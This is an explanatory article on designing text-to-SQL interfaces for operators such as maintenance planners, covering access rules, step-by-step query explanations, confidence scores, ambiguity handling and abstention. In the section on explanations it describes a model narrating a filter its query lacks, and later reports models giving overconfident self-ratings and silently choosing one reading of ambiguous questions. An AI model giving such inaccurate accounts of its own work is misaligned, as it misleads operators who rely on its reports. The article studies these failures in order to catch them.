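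A bed manager may be entitled to know that four patients on a ward are in isolation but not who they are. A contractor may be allowed to see work orders for only one site. Links to source records conflict with such access rules, and the two obvious solutions both have drawbacks.

If the system runs the query with the reader's permissions, the database leaves out the forbidden rows, normally without an error message. A contractor with access to one site who asks how many pumps are late across the company then gets the figure for that site alone. The security settings have caused an omission error, but the list of source records will look complete. If the system runs the query with wider permissions, the figure is complete, but the reader can't open some of the records behind it. The figure itself may also reveal too much, since a count of 1 for isolated patients in a two-bed room comes close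 to identifying someone.

The algebra of provenance can be used to determine who may see an answer. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, reproduce a version by Val Tannen in which the symbols stand for access levels instead of numbers. Records used together take the stricter of their levels, and alternatives take the more lenient. Suppose that W2 and W3 are confidential and everything else is public. P1 is late because of W1 or W2, and since W1 is public, anyone may know that P1 is late. P2 is late only because of W3, so its lateness is confidential. A system could use this method to work out who may see each pump on a list.

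Designers still have to decide what total to show a reader who lacks clearance for some of the source records. Suppose two pumps are late, and a contractor with access to one site can see only one of them. The answer could be 1, which is wrong, or 2 with one pump missing from the list. The second seems better where the rules permit it, as long as the interface shows "2 late pumps, 1 not visible to you". The contractor then knows that the list is incomplete and can ask a colleague with access to check the rest. If the rules forbid revealing that a hidden record exists, the answer should include its scope, for example "1 late pump among the records you can see", so that the contractor does not mistake the site's figure for the whole company's.

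## The case for explaining the query so that operators can edit it

The three work orders behind the correct pump count, W1, W2 and W3, were all due in November. A query for open jobs "due before 1 December" and one for open jobs "due in November" both find exactly those records, so the planner would see the same list and the same answer, 2, from either. But the second query would miss a job that had been late since October, and the planner couldn't tell this from the list.

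People who want interfaces to explain the query argue that operators need to know which rule the system used, because many different rules can pick out the same records. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes the failure that matters as a valid query over real tables that answers a different question from the one the person asked.

A planner who can see the query's rule can also correct it directly, whereas marking a record as wrong leaves the reason unclear. If the planner marks W4, the system has to infer whether the job is wrong because it is closed, because it belongs to P3, or for some other reason. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, considered letting people mark wrong rows in a result but decided against it, partly because a query rebuilt from a few examples may fit those examples and few other cases.

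An experiment with an AI judge suggests that showing the query makes many errors visible. According to *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus accepted 46.6% of wrong database answers about solar cells when it saw only the answers, and 26.0% when it also saw the query and up to 50 rows of its output. It could then notice, for instance, that a query had computed a mean instead of a median. Claude Opus reads SQL fluently, but most operators don't, so they need the same information in another form.

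### Turning SQL into numbered steps

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS that translates a query into plain language by fixed rules. SQLucid, a later system from much the same group, adds the data that each step produces. Together they work like this:

1. *Parse the query.* A program breaks the SQL into a tree, with a branch for each clause, such as the conditions after WHERE.
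2. *Reorder the clauses.* SQL puts SELECT first, but the database can't work out what to return until it has joined the tables and filtered the rows. The program puts the clauses in the order in which the database applies them.
3. *Translate each clause.* Every keyword and operator has a set wording. SELECT becomes "Return", and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on".
4. *Attach the intermediate table.* The program combines each step with the steps before it into a temporary query and runs that on the full database. If the temporary query lacks a SELECT clause, the program fills in `SELECT *`, which returns every column.

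No language model takes part in any of this. For the pump query that leaves out the "open" filter, the result would look roughly as follows:

| Step | Explanation | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pair each work order with its asset | W1 to W7 |
| 2 | Keep the rows where the type is "pump" | W1 to W6 |
| 3 | Keep the rows where the site is "North" | W1 to W5 |
| 4 | Keep the rows where the due date is before 1 December 2026 | W1 to W4 |
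| 5 | Count the different assets | P1, P2, P3: the answer is 3 |

(STEPS would put the three conditions into one step, because they belong to a single WHERE clause. Separate lines seem better for operators, since each line then shows which work orders it removed.)

If the planner opens the table after step 4, W4 appears with the status "closed". The query never used the status column, but `SELECT *` fetches it. The planner adds a step after step 4, "Keep only work orders that are still open", and the system turns it into the condition `w.status = 'open'`. This removes W4, and P3 with it, so the answer becomes 2.

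If someone only swaps a table, column or value, or adds or removes a column, STEPS makes the same change directly in the SQL. It sends anything larger, including a new condition like the planner's, to a small neural model that writes only that clause, so everything the planner has already checked stays the same. Rewording the original question is riskier because the model then rewrites the whole query and could lose the site filter while adding the status filter.

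That small model produced exactly the expected clause 90.6% of the time in tests. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, SQLucid generates a new explanation from the repaired query. Even people who know the tool well can get an edit wrong. When SQLucid's lead author used it on 100 test questions, 89 of the final queries were correct. Five of the failures were misunderstandings, such as asking for the citizenship "French" where the database had "France". A planner who types "open" could make the same mistake if the plant's software stores "OPN". The intermediate table would then be empty, which would make the mistake easy to notice.

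Explaining the query in steps also exposes other faults in the pump example. The explanation of the query that counts rows would end with "Count the work orders", which is plainly not what the planner asked. Step 2 would show the exact match on "pump", so the planner could question it.

When a filter is missing, the explanation has no incorrect line for the operator to spot. One possible aid, described in the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), is to label each clause with the words in the question that it came from. If the site filter were missing, no clause would be labelled with "North", and the interface could highlight that word. This wouldn't reveal a missing "open" filter, because the planner never said "open" and the date condition would appear to account for "overdue". Tian and colleagues argue in the SQLucid paper that people can easily recognise a missing step from the explanation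 and the results, but they did not measure this separately.

### What happened when people used these systems

*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier system, MISP, that has people check the doubtful parts of a query. A text-to-SQL model builds the query piece by piece. When the model assigns a piece a probability below a set threshold, MISP displays a yes-or-no question, such as whether the condition "site equals North" is correct. If the person answers no, MISP shows the model's next choice, up to three alternatives.

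In a simulation where the user always knew the right query, MISP raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 94% and asked less than one question per query on average. When three graduate students with rudimentary knowledge of SQL tried it on 100 benchmark questions, accuracy fell from 89% to 88%. The students often didn't understand the benchmark questions, one of which was "name the city for kanjiža". When they could look at the table contents and the correct SQL beforehand, they reached 94%.

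This is fairly good news for operators, who know what they mean by their own questions, although they won't see the correct SQL first. A bigger problem is that MISP asks only about parts of the query that the model proposed with low confidence. If the model leaves out the "open" filter with high confidence, MISP won't ask about it.

*DIY* (Debug-It-Yourself; Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) lets people test the query themselves. The interface links words in the question to parts of the query, explains the query and runs it on a small sample of the database. Because the sample has only a few rows, people can work out the answer by hand and compare it with the query's result. If something is wrong, they can choose another table, column or query operator from a menu.

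Twelve people tried DIY in an exploratory study that, according to the STEPS paper, reported no objective measures of performance. Query results on the sample may differ from those on the full database, which confused some users. An unlucky sample can also hide an error. If the sample contained W1 and W3 but not W4, the planner's hand count and the faulty query would both give 2. A menu can only replace what is already in the query, so the planner couldn't use it to add the missing filter.

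Both STEPS and SQLucid have been compared directly with MISP and DIY. In the SQLucid study, 30 university students used SQLucid, MISP and DIY for ten minutes each, with eight questions per tool from the Spider benchmark. All three tools used the same text-to-SQL model.

| SQLucid study, average per person | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed, of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Questions completed correctly, of 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
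| Share of completed questions that were correct | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Confidence in the final query, from 1 to 7 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

The STEPS study, with 24 participants, had nearly identical results. Its shares were 57% for MISP, 68% for DIY and 86% for STEPS.

The 85% excludes questions that people skipped or never reached. Counting all eight questions, people answered about 70% correctly with SQLucid. The paper compares the 85% with the 48% of assigned questions for which the first query was already right, but 70% is the fairer figure to compare with 48%, and the gain is still large. Where the first query was wrong, people needed 1.8 edits on average to fix it. The half of participants who had never used SQL averaged 5.4 correct answers, compared with 5.9 for the five who wrote it fluently.

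The remaining 15% of completed answers deserve more attention than the paper gives them. They were wrong, and people presumably believed them, even though the interface was built to expose such errors. Average confidence was still close to the top of the scale.

It isn't clear how much the linked highlights and intermediate tables contributed. STEPS had neither and did just as well. Tian and colleagues had eight people use versions of SQLucid with and without the two features. With the written steps alone, 81.6% of completed answers were correct, and with both features 84.3% were. The number of questions completed rose from 4.9 to 6.4. The features seem to have saved time more than they prevented errors, though eight people are too few to be sure.

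There are also reasons to expect different results from operators. The students had not written the questions and didn't know the databases, which probably made errors harder to spot. But the first query was wrong about half the time, so they had much more reason to read the steps carefully than an operator whose system is right 95% of the time. The teams that built STEPS and SQLucid also adapted the rival tools and ran the comparisons themselves. Some of their members had worked on an earlier test by Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2023), which found that MISP, DIY and a query-diagram tool called SQLVis gave people no significant advantage over writing SQL by hand.

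Tian and colleagues also tested STEPS with a simulated user who spotted every wrong step and described the correction perfectly, and it reached 97.9% accuracy. Real people got about 71% of their eight questions right. The two tests differ in several ways, including the time limit, but the gap suggests that the editing works well and that noticing what to edit is harder than editing it.

### An explanation of what the query should have done

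All of this assumes that the explanation matches the query. A simpler way to produce one is to ask the model that wrote the query to explain it, but the model has also read the question and may describe what was asked instead of what the query does. It may well write "I counted North pumps with open work orders past their due date" even though the query has no condition on status. The planner would then see a correct interpretation of the question next to a wrong number, and would have less reason to doubt the number than if there were no explanation.

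STEPS and SQLucid avoid this by deriving the explanation from the query. A rule-based translator can't add a condition that isn't in the SQL or omit one that is, as long as its rules are correct and cover everything in the query. The rules in STEPS cover only the SQL keywords that occur in the Spider benchmark, but current models use a wider range. When the translator has no rule for a step, the interface should show that it can't explain that step. If it instead shows an explanation written by the model without labeling it, the operator can't tell which explanations to rely on.

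A literal translation may also be accurate but useless. A planner can't interpret "Keep the rows where STS_CD equals 3" unless somebody has recorded that 3 means "closed". If a model guesses the meaning from the column name, the original problem comes back.

In *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes out its steps before the query. Each step has a plain-language description and a fragment of SQL, so a program can compare the fragments with the final query. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions about hospital records, every table, column, value, join and aggregate in the final queries also appeared in a fragment. At least 99.95% of what the fragments contained also appeared in the queries.

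These impressive figures compare one piece of SQL with another, but the clinician reads the description. A second problem is that, after the model has finished, the system replaces values in the query that don't occur in the database with close matches that do. It logs each change, but the model has already written its steps, so a step may name a different value from the one the database searched for. Generating the wording from the query that finally runs would solve both problems.

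Writing out the steps lowered the accuracy of the smaller of the two models from 90.7% to 87.0%, because the model chose more wrong tables, columns and values. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the system also gave the model matching values and column names from the database.

A query can be wrong even when its explanation describes it exactly. In one example, the question was how many patients "had icd9 code 5771". In that database, the code can stand for a diagnosis, chronic pancreatitis, or an operation, radical cystectomy. The system counted patients with the diagnosis, but the benchmark's answer was based on the operation. The explanation specified diagnoses, so a clinician who had meant the operation could have caught the error. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would notice such errors.

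Researchers sometimes also ask that an explanation reflect how the model reached its output. That is much harder to guarantee, and operators can probably do without it. The query produced the figure on the planner's screen, whatever led the model to write it, so an accurate account of the query covers the part that can make the figure wrong.

### Diagrams and worked examples

Plain-language steps become long when a query contains other queries. *QueryVis* (Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2020) draws the logic of a query as a diagram instead. After a tutorial of two or three minutes, 42 people recruited online interpreted queries faster with the diagrams than with SQL alone, and there was some evidence that they made fewer errors. The study did not compare diagrams with plain-language explanations, which is the comparison that matters for operators. SQLucid uses sentences, on the grounds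 that diagrams can become too complex for non-experts.

APEL, a system by Zhong and colleagues (2022), takes a different approach and doesn't explain the query at all. It runs several candidate queries on a tiny example database and asks the person which output is right. For the pumps, the example might have two North pumps. One has three late jobs, all open, and the other has one late job, which the crew has closed. The planner only has to say how many of these pumps have overdue work:

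| Candidate query | Output |
|---|---|
| Counts pumps with open late jobs | 1 |
| Counts pumps with late jobs, open or closed | 2 |
| Counts open late jobs | 3 |

The choice of 1 identifies the right query, and the planner never has to think about filters.

A well-chosen example can also replace several questions. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes a system that keeps a probability for each plausible reading of a question and asks the clarifying question that should reduce the uncertainty most. If the three readings above are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Asking "Should closed jobs count?" separates one reading from the other two and removes 0.92 bits on average. The tiny database gives each reading a different output, so the operator's choice of output removes all 1.58 bits.

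Both methods work only if the right query is among the candidates. If every candidate looks for exactly "pump", none of the outputs will include a centrifugal pump, and the planner will pick the best of several wrong queries. The example must also include data for which the right and wrong queries return different results. These two pumps are both at North, so a query without the site filter would also return 1.

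### When one question leads to dozens of queries

Questions increasingly go to an agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. If the planner asks why North's pumps keep falling behind, the agent might run forty queries on crews, suppliers, spare parts and seasons. People in the SQLucid study completed 6.6 questions in ten minutes, so at that pace forty queries would take them about an hour. The queries also depend on one another, so if an early one counts closed jobs as late, every comparison that uses its result will be wrong too.

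*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for following such an analysis while it runs. One model decides what to investigate and hands plans to several others, which write and run the code. Each plan appears on a timeline as a card, which becomes a summary when the work is done. Lines along the timeline show which data columns each finding used, and clicking a finding opens its code and output. People can pause, rewrite or stop one plan while the others continue. They can also mark a column or finding to focus on or ignore.

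In one case study, a social-media analyst wanted to understand an unclear column called "hot_degree". The agent proposed two plans. The analyst paused both, stopped one and let the other run, then added a new plan based on the three columns that turned out to be most closely related to "hot_degree". Unlike an operator who adds a missing filter, the analyst changed what the agent investigated without checking its calculations.

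The controls in AdaLens are also less exact than the editable steps in STEPS, where an edit changes a particular clause. When someone marks a column as "ignore", the interface instructs the main model to give it low priority, and the effect depends on how the model responds. In another case study, the ignored columns did disappear from later rounds. The column lines are similarly coarse. A planner might notice that the status column has no line because the plan never used it. But a plan that kept only closed jobs would have the same line as one that kept only open jobs.

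Twelve students gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and several said that seeing the process increased their trust or confidence. The study contained no seeded errors, so it can't show whether that trust was justified.

Operators may find it more practical to check the assumptions that many queries share. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) let people edit an analysis's assumptions and plan. With such an interface, the planner could correct "overdue means past the due date" once, before the mistake affects forty queries. If the model writes the list of assumptions, however, it may omit some that the queries rely on, such as "every pump has the type 'pump'". A program could instead compile the list from the queries, with a count beside each condition. An entry such as "status is open: 38 of 40 queries" would direct the planner to the two queries that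 lack the condition and most need checking.

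## The case for showing the system's doubt

A planner with a crew to schedule rarely has an hour to check an agent's forty queries, and even someone who asks twenty questions a shift is unlikely to check every answer. People who favour confidence signals argue that if operators are only going to check some answers, the interface should help them choose which.

Suppose two of the forty queries are wrong and the planner has time to check ten. Ten picked at random would include an average of 0.5 wrong queries. In a clinical test described below, the most doubtful quarter of answers contained half of all the errors. If the signal were that good here, checking the ten most doubtful queries would catch one error on average, assuming the planner recognises an error on seeing it.

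### Where a score comes from

A language model writes a query in small pieces called tokens and gives each a probability. The confidence score that needs the least computation combines these probabilities. Multiplying them gives long queries low scores, even when every token is likely to be right: forty tokens at 0.99 each come to 0.67. Averaging them hides a single low probability. If one of the forty is a column name at 0.30, the average is still 0.97. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) reports better results from a score that ignores spacing and optional keywords and focuses on names, joins and filters.

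Token probabilities give almost no sign of a missing filter, because a condition the model never wrote has no tokens. Extra training can also make the probabilities useless. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the tables and columns for a question, and the model gave its choices probabilities close to 1 whether they were right or wrong.

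The system can instead prompt the model to rate its own confidence, but these ratings tend to be high. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its own queries. It rated its confidence at 0.9 or higher for 99% of them, but only 47% were correct.

Sampling agreement is a confidence score that doesn't rely on the model's rating of its own answer. The system has the model write the query several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and runs every version. The score is the share of versions that return the most common result.

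A separate predictor can also estimate the chance that the query matches the question. It may be a general language model used as a judge, or a smaller model trained on past queries marked right or wrong.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score falls short of this. A program sorts the answers into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For 100 answers, the figures might look like this:

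| Average score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.115. An operator would worry most about the top row, because 12 of the 25 wrong answers have a score of 0.95.

A score can have a low ECE and still not help an operator choose what to check. Since 75 of these answers are right, a system that showed 0.75 beside every answer would have an ECE of zero, even though the scores would be identical. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (2024) recommends rescaling the model's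 probabilities to match how often its past queries were right. Such rescaling normally keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

Two studies scored GPT-4o-mini's queries on the BIRD benchmark. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets where the study reported one:

| Signal | Entezari Maleki and colleagues | Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 (0.52) | 0.64 (0.50) |
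| Token probabilities, plain average | 0.75 (0.19) | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities, names, joins and filters | 0.83 (0.10) | |
| Agreement on the result | 0.76 (0.21) | 0.61 |
| Agreement on the query text | | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Trained predictor, familiar databases | | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Trained predictor, new databases | | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4o as judge | | 0.77 (0.32) |
| GPT-4o and Claude as judges, combined and rescaled | | 0.82 (0.03) |

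In both studies, the models' stated confidence was far too high, but agreement on the result was a respectable signal in one and a weak signal in the other. The studies used different prompts, and Richardson tested only 800 questions from eight databases, so an organisation should probably measure its signals on its own questions before showing them. It should also expect lower AUROCs with a better model. When Richardson switched to the more accurate GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.64 for agreement on the query text and from 0.72 to 0.68 for a GPT-4o-mini judge.

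The trained predictor looks attractive for a plant or a ward, where staff query one database every day. But somebody has to mark enough past answers (Richardson had 6,400 marked examples), and the predictor may get worse when new software changes the tables.

### Agreement on the wrong figure

Suppose the system writes the pump query ten times, and the database returns 3 for seven versions and 2 for the other three:

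| Versions | What they count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Late jobs instead of pumps | 3 |
| 2 | Pumps with late jobs, open or closed | 3 |
| 1 | Late pumps at both sites | 3 |
| 3 | Late North pumps (correct) | 2 |

The system answers 3 with an agreement of 0.7. That is not a 70% chance of being right, and here the answer is wrong.

The score is high partly because three unrelated faults happen to give the same figure. If the program grouped the versions by what they count, the largest group would have four versions and agreement would drop to 0.4, a much better warning. Running the versions on several databases with the same structure but different contents can separate them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* did this with fifty sampled queries per question. When two SQL experts judged the answers, the AUROC was 7 percentage points higher than with a single database for one model and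 1.5 points higher for another, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

More varied data can't help when every version makes the same mistake. If every version searches for exactly "pump", all ten miss P2 and return 1. The versions come from the same model and the same description of the database, so one false assumption can make them all wrong. If they were independent and each wrong 30% of the time, all ten would be wrong only about six times in a million. Richardson found agreement least informative on simple queries, where the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

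Sampling from several models may not help much either. *ABISS* (2026) found that when models answer an ambiguous question without asking about it, they follow a shared default reading rather than choosing one at random. Better models may also make more of these consistent errors. In a clinical benchmark in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of five models, and its remaining errors seemed to come from repeating the same wrong answers.

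A judge can do better because it compares the query with the question. It could detect that nothing in the query limits the count to open jobs. But Richardson's judges received no query results, so they could not have detected how people at the plant had entered P2's type.

### Different doubts need different displays

A planner can see from a low score that something may be wrong but has little idea what to do next. The query may be hard for the model to write, the question may have two reasonable meanings, or a record may be incomplete.

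Ziletti and D'Ambrosi distinguish ambiguous questions from unstable models by sampling in two stages. For the question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", a model first writes out several readings, such as patients who are over 18 now or who were over 18 at diagnosis. It then writes several queries for each reading. Large differences between readings suggest an ambiguous question, and different answers under the same reading suggest an unstable model. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi recommend a clarifying question for ambiguity and human review for instability.

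They tested this on 2,180 answers from five models to questions about patient records, dividing the answers at the middle value of each score:

| | Less ambiguous | More ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| More stable | 1.5% wrong | 3.3% wrong |
| Less stable | 3.8% wrong | 8.9% wrong |

The bottom right cell holds 540 answers, a quarter of the total, and 48 of the 95 errors. A reviewer who read only those answers would see about half of the errors, along with about ten right answers for each wrong one. A score that didn't separate the two kinds of doubt ranked the answers about as well, so the benefit of separating them is that reviewers know what to do about a doubtful answer. Neither score reveals faults in the data, because every query reads the same records.

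For the pump database, suitable displays might be:

| Source of doubt | Example | Display |
|---|---|---|
| The query | Ten attempts give two different figures | A score or colour |
| The question, with two readings | "Overdue work" could mean jobs or pumps | Both figures side by side |
| The question, with many readings | Several rules for "overdue" and several date ranges | A clarifying question |
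| The data | An open job has no due date | A warning that gives the possible effect |

A colour is probably enough to show doubt about the query, since few operators could use the difference between a score of 0.7 and one of 0.8. It would help more if the interface also marked where the versions of the query differed, such as a step that counts jobs in some and pumps in others. All of this assumes that operators will check flagged answers more carefully without accepting the rest unchecked, and only experiments with people can show whether they do.

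### Two readings or a clarifying question

Gomm and colleagues found that in all but two of the benchmarks they examined, most questions were ambiguous.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "average rental price per day". If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $1.50. Four recent models all computed the average of the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also gave the other figure.

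Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests each specified one reading, and the third could be read either way. When a model could compute both readings, it returned both for the ambiguous request in only 15% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. When it left out a reading, it usually computed that reading correctly if asked for it alone.

Their remedy is to make the system first decide whether a request is ambiguous, then answer each reading separately. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests that had every reading answered by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. If the planner asks how much overdue work the North pumps have, the system can reply "3 late jobs, on 2 pumps", so the planner doesn't have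 to choose between counting jobs and counting pumps.

Showing a figure for every combination of readings becomes impractical when a question is ambiguous in several ways. Three ambiguities with two readings each would put eight figures on the screen. Asking a clarifying question is better in that case, and also when the answer is a long list or will trigger an action such as a purchase order.

Models can't be relied on to ask clarifying questions, though. In *ABISS*, systems had to respond to ambiguous questions with either a query or feedback. The four large systems gave feedback on 58% to 60% of them, and five others on 30% to 32%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents told to start by listing and ranking their clarifying questions often dropped ones they had already judged relevant. Its solution, PlanPool, keeps the list outside the agent. Among commercial products, according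 to Xu and colleagues, Databricks' Genie and Microsoft's Fabric data agent depend on instructions from whoever sets them up for when to ask a clarifying question, while Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous.

### When a missing value matters

Doubt about the question and doubt about the data can depend on each other. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no amount. SQL skips the empty value when summing, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders are included, and the choice seems not to matter. But if the pending order turns out to be worth $50, the total is $150 with it and $100 without it.

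AskWise pairs each reading of the question with each possible correction of the data and runs the combinations. It asks about a choice only when it has found two combinations that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. It answers once all the remaining combinations agree. In simulated sales tasks with one choice of meaning and three decisions about duplicate records, it asked 0.8 questions on average and always reached the right answer. Asking about every choice took four questions, of which 79% were irrelevant. Answering without asking gave the wrong result in 580 of 1,920 cases.

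The same principle would keep warnings short for the planner. People would soon learn to ignore a system that warned about every empty field. If W5, an open job on P3, had no due date, the interface could show "2 late pumps, or 3 if W5 is overdue". If the undated job were on P1, it would need no warning, because P1 is late anyway.

AskWise's list must include the right readings and corrections, just as APEL's candidate queries must include the right query. The simulation provided all sixteen combinations, but an operational database comes with no such list. The simulated users also always told the truth.

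### Declining to answer

A system can also *abstain*, which means giving no answer when its score is below a threshold. A higher threshold reduces *coverage*, the share of questions that get an answer, and should reduce the error rate among the answers. Richardson combined several signals and set a threshold for each of three target error rates:

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
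|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

No threshold on sampling agreement alone met any of these targets. The model was right only 45% of the time, and a current one would do much better, but some loss of coverage is unavoidable. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and operators will accept a share α of wrong answers among those they see, the interface has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers, even with a perfect signal of which are wrong. For a system that is right 93% of the time and a limit of 1%, that is about 6%, and with real signals the interface would also withhold many right answers.

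*Conformal* methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. For a limit of 10%, the steps are:

1. Collect past questions with known right answers, say n = 199, and record the system's answer and score for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count k, the number of wrong answers that the system would have given.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 0.10, which here allows 19 wrong answers.

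If later questions resemble the past ones, the chance that the system answers a question and gets it wrong is then at most 10%. The 10% is easy to misread because it applies to all questions, including those the system declined. Out of 1,000 questions, the system might decline 600 and get 100 of the other 400 wrong. That would be within the guarantee, but a quarter of the answers operators saw would be wrong. The guarantee also no longer holds when the questions change, as they might at the end of the financial year or after a software upgrade.

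A limit on risk also depends on correct marking. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* set a limit of 10% using the usual benchmark test, which accepts some answers that match only by luck. By the experts' judgement, the real risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. An operational database has no answer key, so people would have to mark the calibration answers, and they too could accept figures that are right by luck.

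Chen and colleagues apply conformal methods earlier, when the model chooses tables and columns. Token probabilities had proved useless, so they trained small classifiers to detect mistakes from the model's internal activity. On BIRD, the system declined to choose tables for about 32% of questions (19% that it would have got wrong and 13% that it would have got right). When it did choose, it picked exactly the right tables 98.9% of the time, compared with 79.7% without abstention. But the guarantee covers only this step. Even with exactly the right tables and columns, the small model that wrote the queries got just 66% of them right.

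### Asking for help with hard queries

A system can ask for help instead of declining to answer. *HLR-SQL* (Eckmann, Urban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a query in stages. The model drafts a small part, runs it, looks at up to ten rows of the result and decides what to do next. It can also ask a person a question, and is instructed to do so after an error message or when the user's question seems ambiguous. In one example, it is looking for instructors who taught in autumn 2009 but not in spring 2010, and asks whether to include external instructors. The system stores the reply and uses it in later steps.

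Eckmann and colleagues tested HLR-SQL on questions from the Spider benchmark after splitting the databases into more tables, so that queries needed between 2 and 20 joins. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini. These are the shares of questions answered correctly at some of the levels:

| Joins needed | DAIL-SQL, an earlier system | HLR-SQL alone | HLR-SQL with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 60.0% | 64.2% |
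| 5 | 23.0% | 33.5% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy was 15.1% for DAIL-SQL, 24.6% for HLR-SQL by itself and 37.7% for HLR-SQL with help, so help added about 13 percentage points. On BEAVER, the benchmark built from company data warehouses, help raised accuracy from 10.8% to 18.2%. HLR-SQL requested help more often when a query needed more joins.

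The "human" in these tests was another copy of GPT-4o-mini that could see the correct SQL. Gains in a plant would probably be smaller, because a real operator wouldn't have the correct query to consult.

Eckmann and colleagues had a language model classify 1,446 of the system's questions, and it judged that people could answer 78% without knowing SQL. But most of those questions were about the database, such as which column stores the genre, and a planner who has only seen the maintenance screens may not know the answer. Only 9% were about the work itself, such as whether an order can have more than one shipping address, and operators are best placed to answer those. The share may be low partly because the test made the databases harder but left its questions unchanged.

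HLR-SQL also has to detect a problem before it asks. The query that looks for exactly "pump" runs without an error, and "How many North pumps have overdue work?" doesn't sound ambiguous, so HLR-SQL would probably return 1 without asking.

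## The case for automatic checks and approved queries before the operator sees an answer

People who favour automatic checks doubt that operators will keep checking every answer carefully when errors are rare. They want programs to do most of the checking before an answer appears, leaving operators to settle questions that programs can't, such as whether "overdue" includes a job waiting for parts.

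In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven data scientists who used AI tools for analysis. Three didn't inspect every intermediate step and relied on the tool unless an output looked wrong. That habit lets silent errors through. Three people are weak evidence, but they had far more practice with code than most operators.

Automatic checks can help even if they miss many errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and operators catch 80% of the wrong answers they review, so that 10 get through. If automatic checks removed half of the wrong answers first, only 5 would get through. Operators might pay less attention once errors became rarer, but in this example their catch rate would have to fall from 80% to 60% before the checks stopped helping.

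### Shared definitions and approved queries

A *semantic layer* is a store of agreed definitions that the model uses when it writes a query. For the pump database it might contain:

| Kind | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Overdue | Status is open and due date is before today |
| Measure | Late assets | Number of different assets with overdue work |
| Join | Work orders to assets | Many work orders can belong to one asset |

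With the first definition in place, the model can use the agreed filter for "overdue" instead of writing its own, so it is less likely to leave out the "open" condition. Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* describes such definitions for Genie, the company's question-answering product. Each has a name, a piece of SQL and a list of synonyms, so "late" can map to the same filter as "overdue".

Genie can also keep lists of the values in a column, up to 1,024 values each for up to 120 columns. In Databricks' example, a question about Florida fails without the list because the column contains "FL". A list for the type column would show the model that "centrifugal pump" exists. But somebody has to refresh the list when new values appear, and Genie doesn't keep lists for tables whose rows are visible only to certain people. A plant that lets contractors see only the rows for one site would not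 have this protection for those tables.

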